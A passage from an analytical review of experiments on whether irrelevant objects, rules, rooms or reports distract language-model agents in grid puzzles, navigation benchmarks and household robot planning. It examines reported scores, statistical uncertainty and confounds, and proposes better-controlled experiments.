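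The samples are also small. A model with a true success rate of 90% would get 25 out of 25 about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). For a score of 15 out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 41% to 77%. If a model solves all 25 puzzles in one condition, it must fail at least six of 25 in another for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. Answers from the same seed share their worked examples, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The drop in the last condition is less likely to be due to chance, because all three models declined there, but the order of the two Gemini models could easily be noise.

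A further problem is that the wall adds a large visible structure, more tiles and a rule that the model has to recognise as inactive. Any of these could lower accuracy, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What a cleaner version would change

A cleaner experiment would start from a puzzle with a ball, a key and [ball is win], and add tiles to it in three ways:

- **Scattered tiles:** [door], [is] and [win] lie apart, so the grid has more tiles but no extra rule.
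- **A rule that does not compete:** [door is stop] is active, but there is no door.
- **A rule that competes:** [door is win] is active, but there is no door.

If success fell equally in all three cases, clutter would be the likely cause. If it fell only with [door is win], the trouble would be choosing between two win rules. The experimenter could then add a worked example in which a win rule names a missing object. If the drop disappeared, the model had probably not known to check whether the object was present. If the model described this check correctly but still tried to reach missing objects, distraction would be a much better explanation.

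Each puzzle should also come in a written form that lists the same objects and rules, to remove errors of vision. It would be better to run the plan in the game than to compare it with a single answer. For instance, if a loose [key] tile is within reach, the player might be able to win with a longer plan than necessary, by making [key is win] and going to the key instead.

### The same game as text

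*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) already includes some of these changes. It is a benchmark that combines six games, including BabyAI and 40 puzzles from Baba Is AI. A program converts each grid into text that lists the active rules, then the position of every object and tile relative to the player. At each turn, the model moves one step in one of four directions or waits, then gets a new description. It therefore has to find its own route and plan as it acts.

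A prompt reproduced in *AutoLibra* (2025), which develops ways to turn human feedback into measures of agent behaviour, contains an example of such a puzzle. The active rules are "ball is win" and "baba is you". The ball is three steps left and two up, and a key is three steps left and one up. An agent that walks left and then up passes over the key. The key would block that path in BabyAI, but here it doesn't affect any route.

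The text format makes some distractors easier to dismiss. Inactive rules do not appear in the list of active ones, so a model no longer has to work out whether tiles line up. It can check whether a rule refers to anything by comparing two short lists. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that reuses these puzzles, records their level names. These names show that the puzzles come in clean versions and in versions with an extra object, an extra rule, both, or an irrelevant rule. BALROG therefore retains the design of the 2024 distractor tests.

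Paglieri and colleagues ran each of the 40 puzzles five times and counted a run as either solved or failed. These were some of the scores in 2024:

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 31.4% |

The standard errors are about three or four points. The image mostly repeated what was already in the text, yet adding it halved Llama's score and nearly halved GPT-4o's. These drops make it more plausible that vision contributed to the errors in the original experiment. But on a level of the original game, *Orak* (2025) found that adding images to text improved scores only slightly or not at all.

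GPT-4o's 33.7% is far below its perfect scores on the simpler distractor tests, but the tasks also differ. Many of BALROG's puzzles require the player to break or make rules, as in the example with the door behind the wall. When Cloos and colleagues tested the three models on three such puzzles, which contained identical objects but needed different plans, the models averaged between 14.7% and 20.0%. Many of the models' failures in BALROG probably come from having to break or make rules and move tile by tile, rather than from distractors.

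On BALROG's official leaderboard, which still accepts new models, Paglieri and colleagues rank models by average progress across all the games. Epoch AI's *BALROG* page takes its results from the same leaderboard. Neither ranking reports separate results for Baba puzzles with and without distractors.

### The original game in 2026

Researchers have also tested models on the commercial game, whose levels are larger and use more kinds of rule, and the 2025 results were poor. *Baba is LLM* (2025) compared several prompts on six models and found weak performance whenever the rules had to change during play, even from models with enhanced reasoning. In *Orak*'s level, the player had to break [wall is stop] and then make a winning rule. Models without built-in reasoning usually managed only the first step, apparently by accident. They often pushed tiles in unintended directions.

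By May 2026 the best models could solve the game's opening levels. *Baba is Agent* (meffmadd, 2026) gave eight models one attempt at each of the first eight levels, with a 20-minute limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all eight, GPT-5.5 solved seven and Claude Opus 4.7 solved five. MiniMax M2.7 solved only the first, where the player just has to walk to the right.

These levels, numbered from zero, contain several things that look important but aren't. In level 3, the flag is a distraction, because the player has to make [rock is win] instead. In level 7, walls seem to enclose the area but don't block anything. The actual barrier is the grass around the tiles [flag] and [win]. The player has to get these tiles out and then build [flag is win] using the [is] from [baba is you], so that the two rules cross. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded. GPT-5.5 gave up, and most of the others ran out of time.

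The walls are probably not the main reason the level is hard, because even without the walls it would need many precise moves and an unusual shared tile. The models also had a tool that listed the active rules and another that found the shortest path around anything that blocked movement. A model could use these tools to discover that the walls were harmless without reasoning about them.

Later results make the walls an even less likely explanation. Migdał and Grabowski, in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, extracted the levels and the game's logic into a text interface and gave each model three attempts per level, each limited to 60 minutes. GPT-5.5 solved all eight opening levels on every attempt, including the level it had abandoned in May. The model and the irrelevant walls were the same, so the time limit, the interface or luck must account for the difference.

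The researchers also checked whether models had memorised the solutions. In an audit of 522 winning runs, they found only one in which a model recalled a walkthrough. The walkthrough was for the wrong level, and the model then won by ordinary search.

Migdał (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* that by August, five models were solving the opening levels on every attempt. Given one attempt at each of the next 15 levels, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol all solved 14 and missed the same bonus level. Smaller models did much worse. Qwen3.8 27B succeeded on 21% of its attempts at the opening levels. The strongest models were also slow. In the earlier trial, a person playing the game on its release day had solved the second group of levels, including the bonus level that no model could solve, about four times as fast as Claude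 Fable 5.

### Why a high score does not settle the question

Models have improved a lot since 2024, and one that solves nearly all of these levels can clearly cope with a good deal of irrelevant material. The material may still slow it down or make it reason more. The original game has no version of level 7 without the walls, so we can't tell how much of the time or reasoning on that level went into dealing with them until somebody removes them and runs the same models again.

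Averaging over many levels also hides the effect. Suppose four of BALROG's 40 Baba puzzles contain a win rule for a missing object, and a model fails those four but solves the other 36. It scores 90% on the game, the same as a model that is never distracted but fails the four puzzles with the hardest rule changes. In the average over six games, the first model's failures lower its score by less than two points (10 / 6 ≈ 1.7).

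Scoring each run only as solved or failed also hides unneeded steps, such as going to the key before the ball. Chen and colleagues looked for environments that were too easy, either because random moves won at least 20% of the time or because models generally won at least 90% of the time. As one correction, they limited Baba Is AI runs to twice the length of the shortest solution. With such a limit, a detour to the wrong object can make the agent fail.

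Comparing each model's success and number of moves on the clean version of a BALROG puzzle and on the matching versions with distractors would directly test the distractors' effect. Five runs per puzzle are too few for this, but a program generates the game's levels, so an experimenter could produce several hundred pairs. For the strongest models, the pairs should require making and breaking rules, so that the puzzles are hard enough for these models to sometimes fail.

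## Do extra objects on a navigation grid distract the model or block its way?

In the simplified version of Baba Is You, the player can walk over an extra key. In BabyAI and most other grid worlds, objects are solid, so an extra key can distract the model, block its route, or both. We can't tell which happened from a lower success rate in a room full of objects alone. We also need to know where the objects were and how they changed the shortest plan.

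### Four to sixteen objects in one room

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on the number of objects. They built BabyAI-Text, a version of BabyAI that describes in sentences what the agent sees in front of it. They trained by trial and reward Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, to choose one action at a time. For comparison, they trained a much smaller symbolic reinforcement learner, which received the same view as tables of numbers.

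A language model and a symbolic learner each had to go to a named object in a single room that also held 4, 8 or 16 other objects. When the number of other objects rose from 4 to 16, success fell by 14% for the language model and by 38% for the symbolic learner. Carta and colleagues suggest that the language model quickly learns to focus on what matters.

These figures reflect how quickly the agents learned more than how skilled they became, because the researchers averaged each agent's success over all of its training. An agent that learned more slowly would score lower even if it ended up just as good. The researchers also ran each condition only twice. An untrained copy of Flan-T5's architecture, with almost none of its language knowledge, never learned the task in any of the rooms, so the extra objects appeared to have no effect on it.

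The objects also blocked the agent's way. A room of this size has 36 open cells. The objects, including the target, fill 14% of them in the emptiest condition and 47% in the fullest, and the agent has to walk around them or move them. The symbolic learner's tables stay the same size however many objects there are, so a longer input can't explain its 38% drop. The drop could come from longer routes or from the difficulty of telling more objects apart.

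Carta and colleagues ran a cleaner test using extra actions. An agent needs only three kinds of action to go to an object (turn left, turn right, go forward), but the researchers offered some agents up to nine, including "sleep" and "think", which cannot block a route. The longer list hurt the other agents but made no difference to the language model. This is decent evidence that a trained language model can ignore options it doesn't need, though training gave it many chances to learn that "sleep" earns no reward, and a model that is only prompted doesn't get those chances.

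### An apple and a plate in the DoorKey task

*LgTS* (Shukla, Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) tests the effect of adding objects that don't change the best route. In its DoorKey grid, an agent has to fetch either of two keys, open a door and reach a green square without touching lava. Llama 2, an open language model, receives a list of the objects and proposes four sequences of subgoals, such as holding a key and then unlocking the door. A program merges the sequences into a graph, and a separate learner practises the steps until it can complete one path. For the distractor test, the researchers added one to three kitchen items, such as an apple or a plate, to both the prompt and the grid.

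They also ran the learner with a correct graph that did not come from Llama 2. This is a useful control because the kitchen items could then affect only the learner's movements, not the choice of subgoals.

| | No kitchen items | One to three kitchen items |
|---|---|---|
| Changes needed to turn the correct graph into Llama 2's | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Success with Llama 2's graph | 92% | 84% |
| Success with the correct graph | 94% | 90% |
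| Training steps with Llama 2's graph | 3.98 million | 4.64 million |
| Training steps with the correct graph | 2.67 million | 3.21 million |

Llama 2's graphs moved further from the correct one, and some of their paths involved the kitchen items. The model was distracted in the strict sense, because it planned to use objects that the task did not need. The effect was fairly mild, since adding one needless subgoal as a side branch takes three changes (a node and two links), and an increase in distance of 1.3 is less than one such subgoal per graph.

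The effect on success is harder to establish. Success fell by eight points with Llama 2's graph and by four with the correct one, so the model's worse planning would account for the other four points. With ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of eight points in one of them, that difference could easily be chance. Training took 17% longer with Llama 2's graph and 20% longer with the correct one, so the extra training probably had little to do with the language model. The learner could also use paths that were still in the graphs and avoided the kitchen items. An agent that had to follow a single plan would not have had those alternatives.

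Replacing some words in the prompt with synonyms, such as "code" for "key", lowered success at least as much, to 81%, although the prompt contained no extra objects. Llama 2 was sensitive to many changes in its prompt, not just irrelevant objects.

### Sixteen kinds of room

The largest experiment on extra objects is the Plan task of LLM-BabyBench, the source of the red-ball prompt. Malek and colleagues give a model the full contents of a single room as text and ask it to write out every action needed to reach the red ball. A simulator then runs the plan. The benchmark's current version tests seven models on 16 combinations of grid size and object count. The scores below are listed in order of object count.

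| Grid | Open cells | Extra objects | Mean plan length | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Kimi-K2.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 36 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6.6 | 100, 98, 100, 100 | 88, 92, 88, 88 | 62, 57, 37, 52 |
| 16×16 | 196 | 20, 40, 50, 60 | 13.6 | 98, 82, 70, 65 | 92, 87, 72, 62 | 42, 25, 15, 28 |
| 24×24 | 484 | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 18.6 | 85, 72, 73, 48 | 83, 77, 72, 52 | 27, 28, 28, 15 |
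| 32×32 | 900 | 120, 140, 160, 180 | 24.4 | 80, 63, 55, 45 | 75, 58, 63, 50 | 25, 17, 30, 18 |

The plan lengths come from OmniBot, a program that solves every room by the shortest route or one close to it. Each score is based on three answers for each of 20 rooms. Answers about the same room tend to agree, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, and small reversals in the table are not meaningful.

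Malek and colleagues place the extra objects to get in the agent's way, but a nearly direct route exists in 79% of the 8×8 rooms and 32% of the 32×32 rooms. The objects are therefore obstacles in some rooms and, by the removal test, distractors in others, and the headline scores combine results from both kinds of room.

The models could mostly predict the effects of actions. In a separate task, they received a sequence of actions and had to say where the agent would end up. On sequences of 26 actions or more, Kimi-K2.5 was right 93% of the time and Opus 77%. When they had to find a plan themselves and the solution took more than 30 actions, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 36% of the time and Opus 22%. The gap is large, though the two tasks use different rooms.

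### The same number of objects in a bigger room

On a grid of a given size, adding objects both lengthens the prompt and crowds the room. Two of the object counts each appear on two grid sizes, which makes it possible to separate these effects.

| Extra objects | Grid | Cells occupied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16×16 | 30.6% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 28.3% |
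| 60 | 24×24 | 12.4% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 26.7% |
| 120 | 24×24 | 24.8% | 48.3% | 38.3% | 51.7% | 15.0% |
| 120 | 32×32 | 13.3% | 80.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

Prompt length can't explain why Opus scored 48.3% in the smaller room and 80.0% in the bigger one. Each object takes up one entry in the prompt, so 120 objects need almost the same amount of text on either grid. The bigger room's prompt is slightly longer, if anything, because more of its coordinates have two digits. Length may still lower both scores somewhat. The difference in scores also counts against the idea that models fail simply because they have to read roughly 120 entries they don't need, since both prompts contain that many.

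The three strongest models all did better in the bigger room in both comparisons, by 20 to 32 points. With 20 rooms per condition, the margin of error is about 28 points for Opus's 32-point gain and about 27 for Kimi's 22-point gain with 60 objects, so neither result would be very convincing alone. The agreement between models adds only limited support because they all received the same rooms. An unlucky draw of hard rooms would have lowered every score, and this may have happened on the 24×24 grid with 120 objects. Going from 80 to 100 objects on that grid didn't lower Opus's score, but from 100 to 120 Opus fell by 25 points, Sonnet by 28 and Kimi by 20. The comparison with 60 objects has no such oddity and is probably more reliable.

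### Does crowding matter only because it makes plans longer?

Success falls steeply as the required plan gets longer. Malek and colleagues define a model's planning horizon as the plan length at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Up to 10 actions | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | Over 30 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 88% | 72% | 60% | 36% | about 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 77% | 48% | 22% | about 25 |
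| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 45% | 13% | about 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 6% | about 9 |

The other three models, two versions of Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-72B, have horizons under seven actions. All these figures come from single answers at each model's default reasoning setting, so more time to reason might extend the horizons.

Solution length matters even when the grid size is fixed. On the 16×16 grid, Sonnet solved 97% of the third of rooms with the shortest solutions and 38% of the third with the longest. Object density has a weaker link with success. On the three larger grids, the correlation between density and success is between −0.21 and −0.41 for the three strongest models, which corresponds to 4% to 17% of the variation in success. On the 8×8 grid, it is close to zero for Opus and Kimi. Since density on a fixed grid is the number of objects divided by a constant,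 these correlations don't show whether the difficulty comes from crowding or from a longer list of objects.

Malek and colleagues conclude that grid size and density both affect performance through the length of the solution. Extra objects force detours, which make plans longer, and models fail more often on longer plans.

The matched rooms don't fit this account very well. Routes are normally longer on a bigger grid, yet the strong models did better there. Malek and colleagues reply that the bigger grid lowers the density of objects without lengthening the path in proportion. But if only length mattered, plans in the bigger rooms would have to be shorter. Leaving out turns and detours, the average route is about 13.6 steps on the 24×24 grid and 19.4 on the 32×32 grid. For plans to be longer in the 24×24 rooms with 120 objects, turns and detours would have to add about six more actions there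 than in the bigger rooms. This is possible in a sample of 20 rooms, but readers can't check it because the paper gives plan lengths only for each grid size as a whole.

A better candidate is whether something stands in the way. Suppose a room has m × m open cells and k objects in random positions. The average route covers about 2m/3 cells, and the chance that any one of them is occupied is k/m². The expected number of objects on a route drawn without looking is therefore about

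(2m/3) × (k/m²) = 2k/(3m)

With 120 objects, this is 3.6 on the 24×24 grid, where m is 22, and 2.7 on the 32×32 grid, where m is 30. With 60 objects, it is 2.9 on the 16×16 grid and 1.8 on the 24×24 grid. In both pairs, the bigger room has longer routes but fewer objects on them, and the strong models did better there.

### L-shaped routes

Opus and Sonnet write out their reasoning, which suggests why objects on the route do so much harm. According to Malek and colleagues, the models work out how far away the ball is in each direction and propose an L-shaped path. They then check the object list for anything on that path. If they find something, they shift the path by a row or column and check again, and they commit to the first path that looks clear.

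In one successful answer on the largest grid, the model planned to go 11 cells east and 14 south. It found a ball blocking the southward stretch, so it moved that stretch three columns west, where the path was clear. This method gives a short plan when a clear corridor exists. If the only way through needs several bends or a step away from the target, the method may never find it, even though a search program would find it easily.

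The method also predicts which rooms a model will solve. Malek and colleagues subtract the length of the shortest conceivable route from the length of OmniBot's plan and call the difference the detour. A plain L-shaped route has a detour of up to about three actions because of its turns.

| Detour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 actions | 99% | 96% | 88% | 53% |
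| 4–8 actions | 69% | 56% | 69% | 10% |
| 9–16 actions | 17% | 18% | 39% | 6% |
| 17 or more | 5% | 5% | 29% | 0% |

We can use these figures to set a rough limit on how much Opus was distracted. About 490 of its 960 attempts were in rooms with a nearly direct route. Its success rate there rounds to 99%, so at most seven of those attempts failed. About 77 of the 490 attempts were on the 32×32 grid, where the prompt lists 120 to 180 objects. Even if all seven failures happened there, Opus still succeeded 91% of the time. Well over a hundred extra objects therefore lowered its success rate by at most about nine percentage points when they left a simple route open. In the 32×32 rooms without such a route, it succeeded less than half the time.

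The objects seem mostly to have blocked Opus's way. But the ball was probably also closer in the rooms with direct routes, so plan length may explain some of the contrast. Malek and colleagues point out that detour and plan length are linked by construction, and that separating them would require comparing different detours at the same plan length. They have the data for this comparison but have not reported it.

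The calculation doesn't extend to the weaker models. GPT-5.4 solved only 53% of the rooms with nearly direct routes, and it could have failed the rest because the objects distracted it or because it plans badly in any room. Kimi failed only 5% of the rooms on all three tries, compared with 14% for Opus. A room's layout explains less when a model fails the room on one try and solves it on the next. On the largest grid, Kimi also returned no answer in 28 of its 92 failures.

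### One ball in the ninth column

Malek and colleagues trace one of Kimi's failures in a 32×32 room with 160 extra objects. The agent starts at (16,20), 15 columns east of the red ball at (1,18). Kimi's plan goes five cells west, three north, then west again along row 17. A grey ball lies on that row at (9,17), and the prompt gives its position. The agent walks into the grey ball nine times, because Kimi had fixed the plan in advance and couldn't see that anything had gone wrong. The agent ends eight steps short of its target.

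The plan would have worked if row 17 had been clear. Ten steps west would have taken the agent to (1,17), right beside the red ball, and its next turn would have made it face the ball. The model had the right target, directions and distances but overlooked one obstacle. Nothing suggests that the grey ball distracted the model.

Most failed plans on this grid contained at least one blocked move: 95% of Opus's, 88% of GPT-5.4's and 69% of Kimi's. A model that has lost track of its position will also make blocked moves, so a blocked move doesn't always mean the model overlooked an object. The rooms are also poorly suited to testing whether models confuse one object with another. They are derived from a BabyAI level in which all the extra objects are grey, so the red ball is easy to pick out.

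Opus checked for blocked paths more in its failed plans than in its successful ones. On the largest grid, it used the word "block" an average of 7.9 times in failed answers and 2.5 times in successful ones. In one typical failure, the model found blockers on three neighbouring rows, returned to the first row, tried to go round the blocker there, ran into another ball, and chose a route that it never finished checking. It kept no record of the routes it had ruled out. With up to 180 objects to compare against every corridor, it also had many chances to miss one.

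The evidence for this account is weaker than the evidence from the scores. Counting words is a crude way to measure checking. The researchers read only one response in full, then used a model to help check the account against others. Kimi returns little text beyond its answer, so it is unclear whether it works the same way.

### When a solver finds the route

Another LLM-BabyBench task comes closer to separating distraction from obstruction. The model lists subgoals, such as going to a key and picking it up, and OmniBot finds the way between them, so an object that only lengthens the walk doesn't change the model's answer.

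Malek and colleagues compared rooms with few and many objects on missions that need only one or two subgoals. With many objects, the share of lists that worked without any additions fell from 98% to 88% for Kimi, from 95% to 80% for GPT-5.4 and from 86% to 35% for Qwen2.5-72B. Distraction may explain these drops, but levels with more objects also tend to have more rooms, which means more doors to open, and their missions probably differ as well. Opus's drop, from 90% to 54%, is even harder to interpret because Opus often misread the prompt's instructions for giving an object's position. Adding objects to the same rooms, with the same missions, would show whether the objects themselves cause the drops.

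### Obstacles under their own name

Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (*Can Large Language Models Be Good Path Planners?*, 2023) had already found a similar pattern on much smaller grids. Their prompts call the objects obstacles and tell the model to avoid them. The agent moves up, down, left or right and never has to turn. They tested GPT-4 in two main ways. In the first, it reasoned in writing before giving the whole route. In the second, it was also told when it was one step away from an obstacle, and it could revise its route up to three times.

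| Grid | Obstacles | Average share of cells blocked | Whole route at once | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 1–5 | 6% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| 6×6 | 1–5 | 9% | 78.7% | 96.1% |
| 5×5 | 1–5 | 12% | 76.3% | 93.2% |
| 6×6 | 6–11 | 24% | 54.4% | 83.0% |

With the same range of obstacle counts, GPT-4 did slightly better on bigger grids, where routes are longer but less crowded. The differences between the first three rows are small for samples of 250 to 336 tasks each, but they match the direction of the matched comparisons in LLM-BabyBench. The drop with 6 to 11 obstacles is much larger. Feedback reversed more than half of that drop, which makes sense if the model usually fails by overlooking an obstacle. In another version, where GPT-4 had to state its position after every move, every failure was a collision.

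Smaller models that Aghzal and colleagues trained on the 6×6 grids behaved differently. One of them, T5-base, scored 97.9% on new 6×6 grids and 85.7% with 6 to 11 obstacles, but only 54.8% on 7×7 grids, a size it had never seen. A larger grid can therefore be harder because its size is unfamiliar, apart from any effect of the objects on it.

Obstacles can also make the goal impossible to reach, as they did in 0.3% of the ordinary test tasks and 15% of those with 6 to 11 obstacles. Aghzal and colleagues excluded these tasks from the success rates and scored them separately. GPT-4 hardly ever recognised that the goal was unreachable. An experimenter who adds objects without checking that the goal can still be reached would count such tasks as failures of the model.

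According to Malek and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by the same researchers found that 15×15 mazes were easier than 25×25 mazes with equal path lengths. The smaller mazes also had fewer obstacles, so this result doesn't contradict the others. It again suggests that path length alone doesn't explain how hard a maze is.

### Dead ends in Coin Collector

Rooms can also be distractors. *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (2018) introduced Coin Collector, a text game in which the player searches a maze of connected rooms for a coin. Each room on the path to the coin has no dead ends attached to it in the easy mode, one in the medium mode and two in the hard mode. The paper calls these dead ends distractor rooms.

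Dead ends pass the removal test, because deleting one leaves the shortest path unchanged. But the player has no map and can identify a dead end only by walking into it. The player then has to go back and remember which exits are left. A low score could therefore come from distraction, poor exploration or poor memory.

Paglieri and colleagues included the game in BALROG, with 40 rooms and a shortest path of 20 steps to the coin. GPT-4o found it once in 20 attempts. The team did not run a version without dead ends, so we can't tell how much the dead ends contributed to the failures.

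The number of moves allowed can matter more than anything the model does. A prompt in *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) describes a maze with the same number of rooms and the same path length, and gives the player 25 steps. Every dead end costs two steps, one in and one out, so the player can afford two mistakes. Suppose that each of 20 rooms along the way offers one correct exit and one dead end, and that the player has to guess. The chance of at most two wrong guesses is

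(1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about one in 5,000. Even a player with perfect memory who was never distracted would almost always run out of steps.

### Objects that leave the route clear

None of these experiments compares a language model's plans with and without solid objects placed only where they cannot affect the best route on a navigation grid. This would be easy on a grid like the red-ball room. When every turn counts as an action and the target is not straight ahead or behind, an empty room has exactly one shortest route, an L-shaped corridor with as few turns as possible. The other L needs one more turn, and a staircase needs several. On a 24×24 grid, the corridor takes up about 14 of the 484 open cells, which leaves plenty of space for 120 objects. A solver can then confirm that the shortest plan is unchanged.

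Since models propose L-shaped routes, some of them will choose the slightly longer L. If an object lies on it, the model has to look for another route, and the object acts as an obstacle for that model even though the shortest plan is intact. The experimenter should therefore keep both corridors clear in one version and only the shorter one in another. Each room would come in five versions, with the agent and the red ball always in the same places:

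- **Empty:** only the red ball.
- **Placeholder text:** the same room, with meaningless text as long as the object list.
- **Both corridors clear:** 120 objects, none of them on either L.
- **Shortest corridor clear:** 120 objects, some of them on the longer L.
- **Both corridors blocked:** 120 objects, at least one on each L.

The difference between the placeholder version and the one with both corridors clear would be the distraction effect. Any further drop in the fourth version would come from models choosing the blocked L, and any further drop in the last would come from obstruction and the longer plan it requires. Moving the objects in the third version closer to the corridors, without adding or removing any, would show whether an open route is harder to check when objects crowd it.

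Opus would probably score close to 100% in the empty rooms, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Adding interior walls to all five versions would make the basic task harder. The experimenter would then have to compute the shortest routes for each set of walls, since there can be more than one, and keep all of them clear.

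## How do irrelevant objects affect household and robot tasks?

A program can list where every object is in a grid world, but a robot in a kitchen has to work this out from its cameras. A language model that directs the robot can receive this information in several forms. Other programs can turn the images into a list of objects or a scene graph, which also records relations such as a mug standing on a shelf. A separate module can monitor the robot and send the model short reports on events. Some models take in the images directly.

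An irrelevant object causes different problems depending on how it is presented to the model. In a list, it is one more entry to skip. In a stream of reports, an irrelevant event adds a message that may arrive while the model is waiting for another one. In an image, the model has to distinguish the object from the target before ignoring it. Real objects also take up space, and *LENS* (2026) lists hidden objects and unfamiliar contacts among the problems that clutter causes for robot arms.

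### Kitchens full of objects that do not exist

In *EmbodiedRAG*, Booker, Byrd and colleagues (2024) tested planners with very long object lists by adding either 290 or 1,135 nonexistent objects. The additions imitated a large building and the mistakes a robot makes when it maps one. In simulated kitchens, a one-armed robot had up to 40 steps for each of 20 easy and 20 hard tasks. The easy tasks name the objects involved, as in "put a tomato on a plate". The hard ones require the planner to work out some of what is needed, as in "cook an egg".

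Four agents, each running on Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o-mini, chose one action at a time. ReAct got the list of objects the robot had recorded only when it requested it, while Full-Mem got the whole list at every step. EmbodiedRAG got a short list of task-related objects and could request the full one, while EmbodiedRAG-strict got only the short list. To make the short list, a language model first names the objects the task probably needs, without any information about the kitchen. For cooking an egg, these might be an egg, a pan and a source of heat. A search program then looks for the closest matches among the recorded objects.

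Raising the number of false entries from 290 to 1,135 did not worsen the strict agent's success, time per step or token use, but it affected all the other agents. With GPT-4o-mini and 1,135 false entries, an average of 15 of the 40 tasks stopped because the input exceeded the model's limit, which would happen with any extra text of that length.

The comparison has no version without false entries, so it can't show how much harm the first 290 did. The short list also removes both text and irrelevant objects, and there was no placeholder control to separate their effects. Nonexistent objects are also unusual distractors, because deleting one from the list changes no plan that works, but an agent can't tell from the list that the object is missing and might reasonably search for it.

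In another test, Booker and colleagues gave the planner irrelevant facts instead of false objects. Each object came with up to 28 attributes, such as its temperature and whether it could break. They also added a version of the strict agent that could retrieve further objects when the planner's reasoning called for them. GPT-4o-mini did badly with all five agents:

| Agent | Success | Seconds per step | Scene tokens per task |
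|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.5% | 2.1 | 1.11 million |
| Full-Mem | 6.6% | 3.1 | 1.30 million |
| EmbodiedRAG | 9.2% | 2.1 | 0.76 million |
| EmbodiedRAG-strict | 13.3% | 1.8 | 0.42 million |
| EmbodiedRAG with feedback | 15.0% | 3.5 | 0.50 million |

Full-Mem's token figure rises to about 2.5 million when it includes an estimate for the trials that hit the input limit. The token savings are large and clear, unlike the differences in success. Out of 120 trials each, the strict agent succeeded about 16 times and Full-Mem about eight. With scores this low, even a strong distraction effect could lower success by only a few percentage points.

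### Objects that the instruction does not mention

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth*, ran a better-controlled test. They used 25 household and office tasks, kept the relevant objects and the prompt fixed, and added 0, 5, 10 or 15 irrelevant objects to the scene graph. They then checked which of the necessary objects the plan included. Over 1,194 requests, the results with no extra objects and with 15 were:

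| Objects the plan should include | No extra objects | 15 extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the instruction | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Implied by the instruction | 68.1% | 56.3% |
| All of them | 82.3% | 75.2% |

The planner almost never left out an object that the user had named, but it did leave out objects that it had to infer. For example, Qwen3.5-9b, a small model from 2026, was given the command "pack my eyeglasses for travel". When the scene contained only the glasses, their case and a backpack, it planned to put the glasses in the case and the case in the backpack. When the scene also contained 15 other objects, including drills and rocks, its plan put the glasses in the case but left out the backpack.

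Part of this drop may come from losing a hint about which objects matter. With no extra objects, the list contains only things the plan needs, so a planner that uses everything on the list will be right. Adding a few rocks removes that hint, and even a planner that isn't distracted by them might do worse, because it now has to decide whether a backpack is part of packing. Comparing 5 extra objects with 15 would avoid most of this problem, since neither list contains only the needed objects. The extra objects also lengthen the prompt, but length alone doesn't obviously explain why performance fell for implied objects but not for named ones.

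### Reports about the wrong thing

In *Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning*, Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of irrelevant reports in a small grid world. A language model, the planner, tells a simple trained agent which objects to examine or pick up, and a reporter module sends the results back as text. In the search task, the planner has the agent examine objects one at a time until it learns which one has a "good" secret property and should be picked up.

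The researchers then made the reporter send irrelevant messages, such as "I have moved up and right", 20% of the time. The planner with 70 billion parameters did somewhat worse, and the performance of the one with 7 billion fell considerably more. Neither had an example of how to handle such a message. The larger model often repeated its instruction until it got the result it needed, or cycled through the objects until it found a good one.

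When the examples in the prompt showed the planner repeating its instruction, the 70-billion-parameter model did as well as it had without irrelevant reports. The smaller model improved but did not fully recover. The irrelevant reports were still present, so the larger model had probably done worse before because the examples hadn't shown how to respond to them.

The smaller model also had more basic problems. In an easier task, the secret property of one object determines which of two others to pick up. Given all the information, the 7-billion-parameter planner named the right object 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Since it struggled even with relevant reports, it had little chance of coping well with irrelevant ones. The larger planner was right 96% of the time.

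### Carrots, spoons and orange juice

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and directly outputs the movements of a robot arm. It usually produces no written plan, so researchers have to infer its intention from where the arm goes. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a model's intention as correct if the gripper came close to the right object at any point. They separately recorded whether the model grasped the object and whether it completed the task.

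The simulated tasks have the form "put the carrot on the plate". Some versions add irrelevant objects, some describe the target indirectly, and some do both. Each cell below gives the rate of correct intention, then the rate of success, in per cent. One version of π0 starts from the model its developers trained, and the other learned robot control from a single dataset.

| Model | Original tasks | Extra objects | Indirect wording | Both |
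|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, developers' version | 99.0 / 47.6 | 82.9 / 25.2 | 89.5 / 26.4 | 38.9 / 10.6 |
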